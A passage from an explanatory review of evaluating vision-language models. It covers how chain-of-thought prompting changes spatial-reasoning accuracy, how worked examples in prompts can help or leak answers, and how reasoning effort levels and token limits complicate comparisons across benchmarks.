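The most common failure is that the model writes something untrue about the image. About 70% of the false relations affirmed what the question asked about the object it named. For instance, a model asked whether a hexagon is on top tends to write that it is.

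The correct information was often still present inside the model. Zhang trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, and applied it as the models wrote the relation. In three models, it recovered the true depth order with a balanced accuracy of 88% to 93%. That doesn't prove the models could have used the information. Altering their internal states along the direction the probe found did not improve accuracy.

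Written reasoning also changes which visual cues a model relies on. In the direct setting, four of the seven models usually chose the lower shape as the closer one. This rule is reasonable for objects standing on the ground but useless for the drawings in which Zhang balanced the shapes' height and size. CoT made all 13 models tested on the balanced drawings rely less on the rule. Models that had relied on it heavily often became more accurate, while some that had been using the overlap correctly became less accurate.

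#### An answer that follows the text

Once a model has written down a relation, its answer usually agrees with what it wrote. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right option a probability of 85%, which fell to zero after the model wrote a false sentence about the shapes.

Agreeing with one's own reasoning is normally desirable. The important question is whether the image can still change the answer, and the swapped-image test measures this. Each drawing has a twin in which the other shape is in front, so the right answer is reversed. The *image effect* is calculated as follows:

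image effect = (% who give the original's right answer when shown the original) − (% who give that same answer when shown the twin),

where the percentages are of a model's answers over many pairs. An effect of 100 means that the answer always follows the image, and 0 means that changing the image makes no difference.

For one pair of drawings, the question is whether a hexagon is on top. In the direct setting, Qwen3-VL-8B answers yes for one drawing and no for the other, so the effect for this pair is 100 − 0 = 100. With CoT, it writes that the hexagon is on top in both drawings and answers yes both times, so the effect is 100 − 100 = 0.

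In that example, the model wrote a new rationale for each drawing. To isolate the final step, Zhang kept the original rationale, removed its conclusion and changed only the image. To run this test on natural photographs, Zhang mirrored 151 of them, which swapped left and right. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, it was right on 91.4% of the original photographs and repeated the same answer for only 5.3% of the mirrored ones, an image effect of 86.1 points. When Zhang kept the model's own rationale the same for both versions, the effect was 1.3 points.

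The other models behaved similarly:

| Images | Image effect, direct answer | Image effect, rationale fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored photographs | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Photographed objects pasted in the opposite order | 20.5 | 3.0 |

These figures are averages over seven open models, in points. The swap is artificial, because in an ordinary test nobody changes the image after the model has described it. But the models also failed to correct themselves when the image stayed the same. In the photograph test, their rationales contained 125 false relations, and their answers about the original photographs kept to every one.

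When Zhang also corrected the first relation in each rationale and let the model continue, five of six models beat their direct scores by 14.3 to 34.9 points. This is good evidence that the written relation drives the result, but it is not a practical remedy because someone has to know the answer to make the correction.

#### A true relation, but the wrong option

A model can describe the image correctly and still choose the wrong option, mostly when the question reverses the relation the model wrote. For example, a model that writes "F is in front of K" should answer yes to "Is K behind F?" After stating a true relation, models chose the wrong option 29.5% of the time when the question reversed it, compared with 2.4% when the question repeated it. For one model, Molmo-7B-D, this kind of mistake caused 61% of the losses.

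### Closed models and checking the image again

The six closed models were not hurt by CoT. Five of them scored at least 99% on the ordinary drawings in both settings, so Zhang made 576 harder questions with smaller overlaps, low contrast, blur and distracting shapes. The table shows accuracy on these questions and the image effect on a sample of 150 with each model's own rationale held fixed:

| Model | Direct answer | CoT | Image effect, rationale fixed |
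|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.7% | 96.9% | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3% | 93.2% | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4% | 78.8% | 1.3 |
| HY4 | 69.2% | 70.9% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0% | 59.4% | 2.7 |

No model's score dropped by a statistically significant amount. The "direct" calls often included hidden reasoning, so the first two columns are not a clean comparison of performance with and without reasoning.

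Gemini, GPT-6 Astra and Claude followed the swapped image even though it contradicted their earlier text. The other three kept to their text, as the open models did. Those three were also the ones that Zhang queried with reasoning turned off. Claude reasoned before every answer about a swapped image and GPT-6 Astra before nearly every one, while Gemini's output doesn't show whether it reasoned. The ability to check the image again may therefore come from reasoning just before the answer rather than from a general difference between the models. Some evidence goes against that explanation, since GPT-6 Astra used no reasoning tokens on 59 easier pairs but still followed the image every time.

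A model that checks the image again does not necessarily correct its own mistakes. Claude's rationale was wrong about the original image in 17 of the 150 hard cases, and its answers in those cases did not show the same reliable use of the image. Zhang concludes that Claude noticed when the image had changed but did not correct a relation that was false from the start.

Training can teach an open model to check the image. Zhang further trained Qwen3-VL-8B on its own rationales, with the right answer always determined by the image. One version of this training raised the model's image effect on mirrored photographs from 1.3 to 90.7 points and cut its CoT loss on the main set from 3.0 points to 0.1. Zhang tried this training on only one model, so others may respond differently.

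### Accounting for the loss

If the answer depends on the written relation, CoT accuracy can be calculated from three quantities. Let W be the share of rationales whose last relation is true. Let t be the share of true relations that lead to the right option, and f the share of false relations that lead to it anyway. Then

CoT accuracy = W × t + (1 − W) × f.

Suppose that a model gets 80% of its direct answers right. With CoT, its written relation is true 74% of the time. It chooses the right option after 95% of the true relations and 10% of the false ones. Its CoT accuracy is

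0.74 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.10 = 0.703 + 0.026 = 72.9%,

a loss of 7.1 points. The loss has two parts:

- *Writing:* 74 − 80 = −6.0 points. This would be the whole loss if every answer matched its written relation.
- *Choosing the option:* 26 × 0.10 − 74 × 0.05 = 2.6 − 3.7 = −1.1 points. The model gains 2.6 points from false relations that lead to the right option, but loses 3.7 from true relations that lead to the wrong one.

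With these values of t and f, the written relation would have to be true about 82.4% of the time for CoT to match the direct score.

Zhang's results include cases with quite different causes. The two parts do not add up exactly to the last column below, because they cover only the questions for which the judges found a written relation, while the last column covers all the questions.

| Model and drawings | Writing | Choosing the option | Total change in points |
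|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, front shape always larger | −21.5 | +0.7 | −20.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D, balanced drawings | +5.0 | −17.4 | −13.1 |
| InternVL3-8B, balanced drawings | +12.4 | −6.3 | +4.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions of the shapes were less accurate than its direct answers. Molmo-7B-D's descriptions were more accurate than its direct answers, but it then chose the wrong option so often that its score fell 13 points. InternVL3-8B also made some wrong choices after describing the shapes, but its descriptions were so much more accurate than its direct answers that its score still rose.

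The formula is largely arithmetic, so its good fit is not independent proof of the explanation. It also cannot predict the effect of CoT before a test, because a tester must first collect and check the rationales, but it is useful for locating the problem. On questions about depth in natural photographs, nearly all of the change in score came from writing. Across 13 combinations of model and benchmark, the difference between written-relation accuracy and direct accuracy matched that change to within 1.3 points on average.

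### Which spatial tasks gain and which lose

Zhang also tested the models on 767 questions about natural images from BLINK and 3DSRBench, a benchmark of 3D relations. Over all of these questions, no model's score changed significantly. Separating the tasks reveals both gains and losses. The averages below are calculated from the scores of the seven main open models:

| Task | Direct answer | CoT | Change in points |
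|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth (BLINK) | 76.5% | 69.3% | −7.1 |
| Spatial relations (BLINK) | 81.3% | 76.2% | −5.1 |
| In front (3DSRBench) | 63.9% | 62.1% | −1.7 |
| Closer to the camera (3DSRBench) | 74.1% | 72.9% | −1.3 |
| On the left (3DSRBench) | 33.0% | 37.0% | +4.0 |
| Above (3DSRBench) | 55.1% | 60.4% | +5.3 |
| Higher (3DSRBench) | 51.3% | 59.0% | +7.7 |

All three gains are on tasks where direct answers scored close to or below the 50% expected from guessing. The accounting suggests that this is because a written relation does not have to be very accurate to improve on a poor direct answer, but can easily be worse than a good one. Each task has only 100 to 143 questions, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

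Other studies show that a broad label such as "spatial reasoning" is a poor guide to the effect of CoT. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 150 questions in six categories. On multiple-choice questions, CoT lowered InternVL3-78B's score from 62.0% to 59.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 54.7% to 36.7%. The researchers say that CoT reliably improved only orientation scores, but on multiple-choice orientation questions InternVL gained 4 points and Gemini lost 32. On size and scale, InternVL lost 12 points and Gemini gained 12.

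Each category has 25 questions, so one answer changes its score by 4 percentage points, and these results cannot establish which categories benefit. Gemini's multiple-choice score recovered to 57.3% when Wasi and colleagues asked it to review its CoT reply, so much of the loss was easy to reverse. The baseline for Gemini's free-form answers is also doubtful, because a score of 38.24% is impossible on 150 questions marked right or wrong.

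Embodied tasks, which test skills a robot would need, produce similarly mixed results. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 14 such skills, from pointing at an object to planning the next action. The effect of CoT varied by model and skill. Most gains were under 10%, and some scores fell. The researchers attributed 54.8% of GPT-4o's errors to perception and 22.4% to reasoning.

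*VIEW2SPACE* (Ke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that CoT did not improve open models' accuracy on multiple-choice or counting questions that require combining several views of a scene, and sometimes lowered it. These questions require the model to connect what each view shows, but the rationales were often repetitive and did not bring the views together. The researchers suspect that some direct answers had relied on shortcuts.

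Ke and colleagues changed this by training versions of Qwen3-VL-4B on about 300,000 examples from computer-generated scenes. The version trained on written steps as well as answers scored 59.57% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 36.50% for the version trained only on answers. Its counting score was only slightly higher, at 51.43% compared with 50.08%. A third version learned to give the position of each important object in the image as it reasoned. It scored 64.93% on multiple choice and 54.99% on counting, but those scores dropped to 33.95% and 29.10% when the researchers made it answer directly.

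## Putting worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples placed before the question can show a model how to phrase its answer, what an unfamiliar label looks like or what the task is. They help little when the model doesn't need this information, and the longer prompt may lower its score.

### Choosing the examples

The tester has five choices to make:

- *The pool* is the set of solved questions that supplies the examples. Testers often use the benchmark's training questions, which resemble the test questions but are separate from them.
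- *The number* of examples is usually between 1 and 32.
- *The selection rule* can be random, or it can retrieve the examples most similar to the test question. For retrieval, an encoder such as CLIP turns each image and its text into a list of numbers, and software picks the examples whose lists are closest to the test question's.
- *The order* matters because a model may copy the answer of a recent example.
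- *The content* of each example can be the answer alone or a rationale followed by the answer.

A model may also favour whichever answer occurs most often in the examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, guarded against this by including each possible answer equally often where they could. For each task and number of examples, they drew ten sets, tested every question with every set, and reported the mean and standard deviation. With only one set, the result of a lucky or unlucky draw could be mistaken for an effect of the examples.

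### What the examples cost

Suppose an image takes up *v* tokens, the question text *t* and a rationale *r*. A prompt with *k* examples then contains about

(k + 1) × (v + t) + k × r tokens.

If we assume 1,000 tokens for an image, 100 for the question text and 150 for a rationale, a question without examples needs 1,100 tokens. Sixteen examples raise this to 18,700, or 21,100 with rationales. For the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro, the total grows from 1.9 million tokens to 32.4 million, or 36.5 million with rationales. Rationales add only about 13% because most of the tokens come from the images. Using the same examples for every question can save money, because many providers charge less for the start of a prompt if they have already processed it. Retrieving different examples for each question loses most of that saving.

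Some models have context windows too small to hold many examples with images. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* that both versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored 0% with 8 or 16 examples because they no longer gave a valid option. LLaVA-1.5 has a context window of 4,096 tokens and uses 576 per image. The five images in a four-example prompt take 2,880 tokens, which fits, but the nine images in an eight-example prompt take 5,184.

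### How examples leak answers

If the pool contains the test questions, retrieval will put the test question and its answer into the prompt, because the question is its own closest match. Random selection leaks less: sixteen examples drawn from a pool of 500 include the test question 3.2% of the time. A model that otherwise scores 60% and copies the answer whenever it appears would gain about 1.3 points.

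Removing the exact question from the pool of worked examples is not always enough, since several questions can share an image. MatCha, the benchmark by Lai and colleagues, has 1,500 questions about 1,260 images. Two of them ask about the same stress-strain curve, and a solved version of one could help a model answer the other. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the test images out of the pool.

Even without a leak, very similar examples can inflate a score. In *Unveiling Effective In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) had two older models, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, write captions for photographs. When the examples showed similar photographs, the models tended to copy the examples' captions. This raised their scores on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. Copying could do this without requiring the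 models to analyze the new photograph more carefully. Using more examples also generally raised CIDEr scores, but the measured match between caption and image improved less and sometimes got worse.

### Questions that need no examples, and tasks that do

*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; not the MMEVALPRO team) distinguishes two kinds of task. In the first, the question is well defined without examples. The profit-margin question has one right answer whether or not the prompt includes other charts, so examples mostly show what form the answer should take.

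Other tasks have no right answer until the examples supply a rule:

> (Image: 3 ? 2)
> Answer: 6
>
> (Image: 4 ? 5)
> Answer: 20
>
> (Image: 7 ? 3)
> Answer:

The question mark stands for multiplication, so the answer is 21. The examples have to be chosen carefully, because "2 ? 2" with the answer 4 would fit addition just as well. Similarly, if the examples use invented labels, such as "dax" for one strange object and "blicket" for another, the model can learn what to call the next object only from those examples.

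On this second kind of task, a model that scores above chance must have learned something from the examples. A higher score on a well-defined question is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned only how to write its answer.

### Evidence that examples mostly convey format

Huang and colleagues tested models with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples. The table gives the percentage accuracy without examples, then the best accuracy with them. The questions in TextVQA are about text in photographs, those in OK-VQA require general knowledge, those in ScienceQA cover school science, and those in M³CoT require several steps of reasoning.

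| Model | TextVQA | OK-VQA | ScienceQA | M³CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 53.9 → 74.6 | 20.1 → 44.0 | 84.0 → 84.4 | 42.5 → 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct answer | 77.1 → 78.5 | 40.5 → 50.5 | 88.0 → 89.7 | 62.5 → 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.4 → 84.8 | 58.7 → 62.7 | 89.0 → 87.7 | 63.0 → 60.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 73.4 → 73.7 | 44.5 → 49.0 | 98.6 → 98.2 | 73.5 → 69.0 |

The comparison favours prompts with examples because it uses the best of four attempts with them but only one attempt without them. Even so, the last two models were less accurate with examples on both ScienceQA and M³CoT.

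The large gains are on TextVQA and OK-VQA, where software compared the model's words with accepted answers. On the other two tests, GPT-4o mini judged the replies, and no model in the table gained more than 2 points. Llama's TextVQA score rose by nearly 21 points with one example, and further examples added almost nothing. This would be expected if one example were enough to show the model how short its answer should be.

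The four tests also differ in content, so the marking may not explain the whole difference. But *VL-ICL Bench* (2024), a set of tasks for learning from examples with images, reports a similar effect. The advantage of including examples in the prompt shrinks drastically when a language model judges the answers.

As a control, a tester can run the same examples with their images and without them, as in Flamingo's text-only examples. Any gain that remains without the images cannot come from what the images show.

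#### Random or similar examples

Huang and colleagues also varied where the examples came from. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 32 examples, in percent:

| Test questions | No examples | Random, same dataset | Similar, same dataset | Random, other dataset | Similar, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 79.1 | 77.9 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.1 |
| OK-VQA | 54.1 | 55.4 | 59.1 | 52.8 | 48.6 |

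On OK-VQA, similar examples raised scores by 5 points when they came from the same dataset and lowered them by 5.5 when they came from TextVQA. Huang and colleagues suspect that models match surface patterns, such as the form of the answers, instead of learning how to solve the problem. That would explain why similar examples with the wrong kind of answer did the most harm. However, the older model IDEFICS2 improved by about 4 points on TextVQA whichever dataset the examples came from.

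#### Examples for models that reason

Examples that contain only answers conflict with the training of a model that learned to write rationales. Huang and colleagues had such models write rationales for the examples and included these in the prompt. With eight examples, adding the rationales raised LLaVA-CoT's score on M³CoT from 42.3% to 51.0%. The model scored 56.3% without any examples, so the rationales recovered only part of the loss.

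Better rationales made little consistent difference. Huang and colleagues removed examples that the model had answered wrongly, supplied the dataset's own explanations, or did both. Most scores changed by less than 2 points. The largest improvement was 7.3 points, for InternVL2.5-4B-MPO on M³CoT, but the model still scored lower than it did without examples.

Huang and colleagues conclude that current vision-language models do not use examples effectively. Most of their evidence does not establish this, because a model can also fail to improve when the examples contain nothing new to it. InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, for instance, already scored 98.6% on ScienceQA, and its developers had trained it on ScienceQA questions. The experiments support the narrower claim that examples do not reliably raise scores on well-defined questions.

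### FewMMBench: 26 small models

FewMMBench, a benchmark by Dogan and colleagues, confirms this on a larger scale. Its nine tasks include counting, spatial relations and the order of events, and each question has two to four options. The team tested 26 open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters without examples, with random examples, with similar examples, and with similar examples that included rationales.

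The changes below are calculated from each model's average over the benchmark, in points:

| Change of setting | Models | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples → 4 random | 23 instruction-tuned | +0.4 | −6.7 to +7.3 |
| No examples → 4 random | 3 not instruction-tuned | +36.4 | +22.6 to +43.8 |
| 4 random → 4 similar | All 26 | −0.6 | −3.5 to +1.4 |
| 4 similar → the same with rationales | All 26 | −0.4 | −2.3 to +1.5 |
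| 4 → 8 similar, both with rationales | All 26 | −5.2 | −24.1 to +0.9 |

Of the 23 instruction-tuned models, 11 did better with random examples, 11 did worse and one stayed the same. The split between tuned and untuned models is approximate, because the results label every version of InternVL3 as instruction-tuned, even though the list of models includes untuned ones.

The three untuned models probably gained so much mostly because the four examples showed them how to format an answer. Without examples, two of them scored 18.4% and 15.8%, while guessing would get at least 25%, so they must often have failed to give a readable answer.

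Dogan and colleagues state that CoT prompting degraded performance for all the models, but in their own averages, adding rationales to four similar examples raised the scores of 10 of the 26. Most of the changes were small. The serious losses came with eight such examples, when 25 models did worse than with four. InternVL2.5-4B dropped from 70.1% to 46.0%. The failures that Dogan and colleagues describe include malformed replies and reasoning that repeated until it reached the token limit, so unreadable answers may again account for part of the loss.

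#### Were the rationales good enough?

Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the rationales. When its answer was wrong, Dogan and colleagues gave it the correct label and had it write a new explanation. A model that has misread an image can write a plausible explanation for the correct label while still misreading the image. The resulting example is a poor one for a visual task because it describes the image incorrectly, even though its answer is right.

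Three people checked 450 of the examples and found that 82.2% had correct final answers. They rated the reasoning 4.0 out of 5 on average. Dogan and colleagues infer that the poor results come from the tested models, not the prompts. But a prompt with more examples is more likely to contain a wrong answer. If each example has an 82.2% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, all the answers would be correct in 46% of four-example prompts and 21% of eight-example prompts.

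Bad rationales could therefore account for some of the drop, but probably not most of it, because Huang and colleagues improved the rationales in their own tests and still rarely beat the scores without examples. Neither team's tests show much about how much carefully written human rationales could help a larger model.

### Materials science: a large gain for some models

The MatCha results look very different. Lai and colleagues wrote 994 of the questions with GPT-4o's help from figures in scientific articles. They converted the other 506 from the labels of three collections of electron-microscope images, which ask, for example, which of three microstructures a titanium alloy has. On these 506 questions, GPT-4o rose from 52.17% without examples to 73.52% with 16:

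| Model | 0 examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 69.0% | 70.6% | 68.4% | 73.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.6% | 42.7% | 76.1% | 78.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.7% | 71.5% | 69.8% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 55.9% | 54.9% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 46.6% | 55.5% | 52.4% | 48.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.7% | 34.2% | 38.3% | 32.4% | 34.6% |

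Claude is ahead with 4 or 8 examples, and Llama is ahead with 0, 2 or 16. Claude's score varies so erratically with the number of examples that a result from any single number would be misleading.

About 15 points of GPT-4o's 21-point gain came from the 267 alloy questions, where its score rose from 60.3% to 89.1%. Nearly all the rest came from 206 questions about the structure of steel. On the 994 questions from articles, 16 examples added only 2.6 points.

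The alloy questions fall between the two kinds of task. A metallurgist can tell an "acicular" structure from a "lamellar" one without examples, but a model may know the words without knowing what the structures look like under a microscope. In that case, the examples link the labels to images. The article questions cover many materials and techniques, so a solved question about one figure is usually little help with the next.

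The examples may also have helped by showing which labels were most common, since Lai and colleagues drew them at random. Some prompts may even have included the test question itself, because the examples came from each question's own data source and Lai and colleagues do not say that they excluded test questions. This is unlikely to explain the main result, though. If the examples for the 33 questions about defects had come from those same 33 questions, a 16-example prompt would have contained the test question almost half the time, yet GPT-4o got only one more of the 33 right than it did without examples.

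#### CoT on the same questions

CoT prompting without examples helped GPT-4o much less, raising its score on all 1,500 questions from 59.1% to 59.5%. Claude gained 0.8 points, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick lost 9.1. GPT-4o classified 100 of its own errors by cause and attributed 71% to missing knowledge of materials. If that is roughly right, step-by-step reasoning could do little to fix most of its errors because it lacked the knowledge to reason from.

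The test was also weak because its prompt contradicted itself. Lai and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to an instruction that already told the model to answer directly without any explanation. The largest reported gain, 5.8 points for Janus-Pro-7B, is also doubtful. The model's CoT results are almost identical to its results with 16 examples, where Lai and colleagues report that it failed to give valid options. At least one of the two rows is probably a mistake.

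### When examples correct an expectation

The difference between FewMMBench and MatCha could come from the size of the models or from what the models had to learn from the examples. The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that both matter. They asked models well-defined questions about ordinary images and about images edited to contradict a model's prior knowledge, such as a picture of a peacock with three legs. Models often answer two when asked how many legs are visible.

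The examples included both ordinary and edited images where possible. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on the edited images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the edited images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had taught only the answer format, scores on both kinds of image should have risen about equally.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited images. Shuffling the answers in the examples hardly affected small models, which suggests that they made little use of the content. FewMMBench tested only models of up to 9 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to larger ones. A larger model can still do worse with examples, as Qwen2.5-VL-32B did on MatCha.

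Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger models could already detect the visual evidence but answered according to prior expectations instead. The examples also gave the models a hint that the test contained altered images, which may explain why the 32-billion-parameter model lost 7 points on counting legs in ordinary pictures while gaining 32.6 on edited ones. Such a hint is a legitimate way to elicit what the model can do, but the score without examples is more relevant for estimating how often it will miss an oddity it hasn't been warned about.

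The examples also changed the models' ranking. Among five models of roughly 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 ranked last without examples (44.1%) and third with 16 examples (74.5%).

### Tasks that only the examples define

On tasks of the second kind, models can learn from examples but do so less well when the examples are images. In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) created 38 tasks with hidden rules about rows of shapes. One rule is to name the second of five shapes. Each task has one version that lists the shapes in words and another that shows them in a picture. The answers are text in both, and the examples never overlap with the test questions.

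With 16 examples, six open-weight models scored 20 points lower on average with pictures than with words. The table shows two of them, in percent:

| Type of rule | Gemma 4 31B, words | Gemma 4 31B, pictures | Qwen3.5-27B, words | Qwen3.5-27B, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select a shape | 95.1 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 51.6 |
| Compare shapes or test for an even number | 65.0 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| Count shapes | 95.3 | 68.9 | 89.8 | 73.3 |
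| Rearrange or merge shapes | 57.4 | 16.0 | 52.3 | 21.8 |

The tasks in the second row have two possible answers. On most of them, the models scored close to chance in both versions, so the small gap is not evidence of good vision.

A low score with pictures could mean that the model failed to work out the rule or that it failed to apply the rule to the image. Xue and colleagues separated these possibilities by telling the model the rule. Scores were still lower with pictures than with words, so part of the difficulty lies in carrying out a known task on an image. On five tasks with large gaps, GPT-5.4 performed strongly with pictures when it had all three of a general instruction about the kind of task, its thinking mode and captions naming the shapes. None of these helped reliably alone. The captions supply much of what the model would otherwise have to recognize in the image, so this result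 should not count as its score on images.

In the more demanding *MMCL-Bench* (2026), models must learn a rule or procedure from visual teaching material and apply it to a new case. GPT-5.4 with thinking did best, solving 26.5% of the 102 tasks, followed by Qwen3.6-Plus at 20.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 19.6%. Stronger models have come out since. The marking is strict, and a model fails a task if it misses one coordinate, table row or step. The models met a much larger share of the individual criteria.

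## Models that reason by default: effort levels, token limits and tools

Most experiments with direct and CoT prompts used models that reason only when the prompt leads them to. Reasoning models, which include the leading models of late 2026, often reason in text hidden from the user, so changing the prompt may leave most of their reasoning unchanged.

### Hidden reasoning under a direct prompt

The instruction "Answer directly with the option letter" restricts only the reply. A reasoning model can obey it and still calculate all four profit margins in hidden text before it writes "C". The prompt and the reasoning mode are therefore separate choices, and together they give four settings:

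| | Direct prompt | CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode off | The letter alone | A visible rationale, then the letter |
| Reasoning mode on | Hidden reasoning, then the letter | Hidden reasoning, a visible rationale, then the letter |

When reasoning mode is on, the model reasons before it replies, so a CoT prompt only adds a visible rationale. This may be why the prompt hardly changed GPT-5's average on spatial tests. A tester can measure the effect of reasoning by keeping the direct prompt and switching the mode on and off. Vals AI used a CoT prompt in both of its tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which let the model reason in its reply even with the mode off. The 1.85-point difference between the tests therefore probably understates the effect of reasoning.

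Testers cannot turn off reasoning in some models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 always reasons and adjusts how much it reasons to the prompt. Testers can only choose among five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. For such a model, the lowest level comes closest to a direct answer.

Turning the mode off doesn't guarantee a direct answer either. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a run on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic turned off both thinking and tools to estimate how many answers the model had memorised. The model scored 24.0%, but some of its replies contained more than 5,000 tokens of deduction. Among the shorter replies, 15.1% were right. In another test,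 on software vulnerabilities, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 with "no thinking" but gave it a "think" tool for reasoning between steps.

The number of reasoning tokens is better evidence of whether a model reasoned than the name of the mode. If the provider reports these tokens separately, a tester can publish the average for each setting so that readers can see whether a "direct" score involved any reasoning.

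### What the tester has to set

Besides the prompt, the tester of a reasoning model has these controls to set:

- *Reasoning mode* turns reasoning on or off, or lets the model decide question by question.
- *Reasoning effort* is not a quota, and a model at the highest level may still spend little on an easy question.
- *Token limits* apply to one reply or to a whole task, and a limit that is ample for one model can cut off another that reasons at greater length.
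- *Time limits* have a similar effect, but they also penalise slow servers. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 82% for Mythos Preview. With a limit of four hours, about four times the original, and corrections to some tasks, the score was 92.1%.
- *Attempts* can raise a score or merely steady it, depending on how the tester combines them. Over five runs of WebArena, a test of using websites, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.0%. It solved 74.0% of the tasks in at least one of the five, as Anthropic reports.
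- *Tools* let the model act on the image, for example by enlarging part of it or running code on it.

### "High", "xhigh" and "Max"

A shared effort label would be a convenient way to equalise models, but developers do not use the labels in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for that system, compares models at three differently named levels. These are its MMMU-Pro scores without tools:

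| Model | Effort label | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | xhigh | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Max | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Max | 73.9% |

Effort labels are not standardised across models. "High" is the default for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only the third of five levels for Claude Fable 5. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives the cost of running ten benchmarks as $892 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $2,304 for GPT-5.2 at xhigh and $2,486 for Opus 4.6 at max. Prices per token also differ, so these figures don't show how much computation each model did, but they do show that effort labels don't equalise spending.

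The table's rule is still reasonable. For a similar comparison, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* states that it uses the rival models' maximum reasoning setting where a result is available. Google also offers Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation and that the company lists as a separate system, so Google's maximum setting is either "High" or Deep Think, depending on whether the reader regards them as one model. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 84.6% for Deep Think, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at "High".

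Independent testers also have to deal with effort labels that differ between developers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran all their models with what they call high reasoning effort, which meant xhigh for Anthropic's models and high for OpenAI's. A label's meaning can also change for a single model. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that effort settings may have changed slightly since one of its tests, so some scores may not be exactly reproducible.

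### Matching by label, tokens, cost or best level

The basis for matching can decide which model comes first. Take two invented models, where A costs 16 times as much per token as B:

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 70% | 4,000 | 8 cents |
| A, max | 74% | 16,000 | 32 cents |
| B, high | 71% | 16,000 | 2 cents |
| B, max | 73% | 64,000 | 8 cents |

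When both models are set to "high" effort, model B leads by one point. Model A leads by three points at 16,000 tokens per question, but B leads by three at 8 cents per question. With each model at its best effort level, A leads by one point.

Matching by *label* is the easiest method to repeat and reflects what a user selects in a menu. It is most useful for comparing models from one developer, though the amount of reasoning done under the same label can still differ between generations.

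Matching by *tokens* comes closer to equal computation. But a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, and tokenizers divide the same text differently. Anthropic found, for example, that some test prompts in a group of up to about a million tokens did not fit in Claude's million-token window. Models also differ in how many tokens they use for an image.

Matching models by *cost* is useful to buyers, and prices partly reflect the size of the model. But prices also include the provider's profit and can change overnight while the model stays the same. Models with similar scores can differ in cost. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives average costs per task of $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $1.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that these models differ more in cost than in capability. In a cybersecurity test, Google DeepMind found that, after accounting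 for cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it.

Matching models by their *best level* suits a safety test, but it requires a run at every level because the maximum is not always the best. On MCP-Atlas, which tests models' use of many software tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at max. Anthropic put the lower figure in its main table to avoid cherry-picking. Google's model card repeats the 59.5%, which places Opus 4.6 behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 (61.3%) and GPT-5.2 (60.6%). With 62.7% it would have been ahead of both, although a fair comparison would also test those two at a second level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally named max as the model's best level in a simulated vending-machine business, and a correction two days later changed this to high.

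McFadyen and colleagues propose plotting the score against the number of tokens and comparing models over the same wide range. This seems the soundest way to track progress over time, because readers can compare models at the token budget they choose instead of the one fixed by a single score.

### How scores change with the token budget

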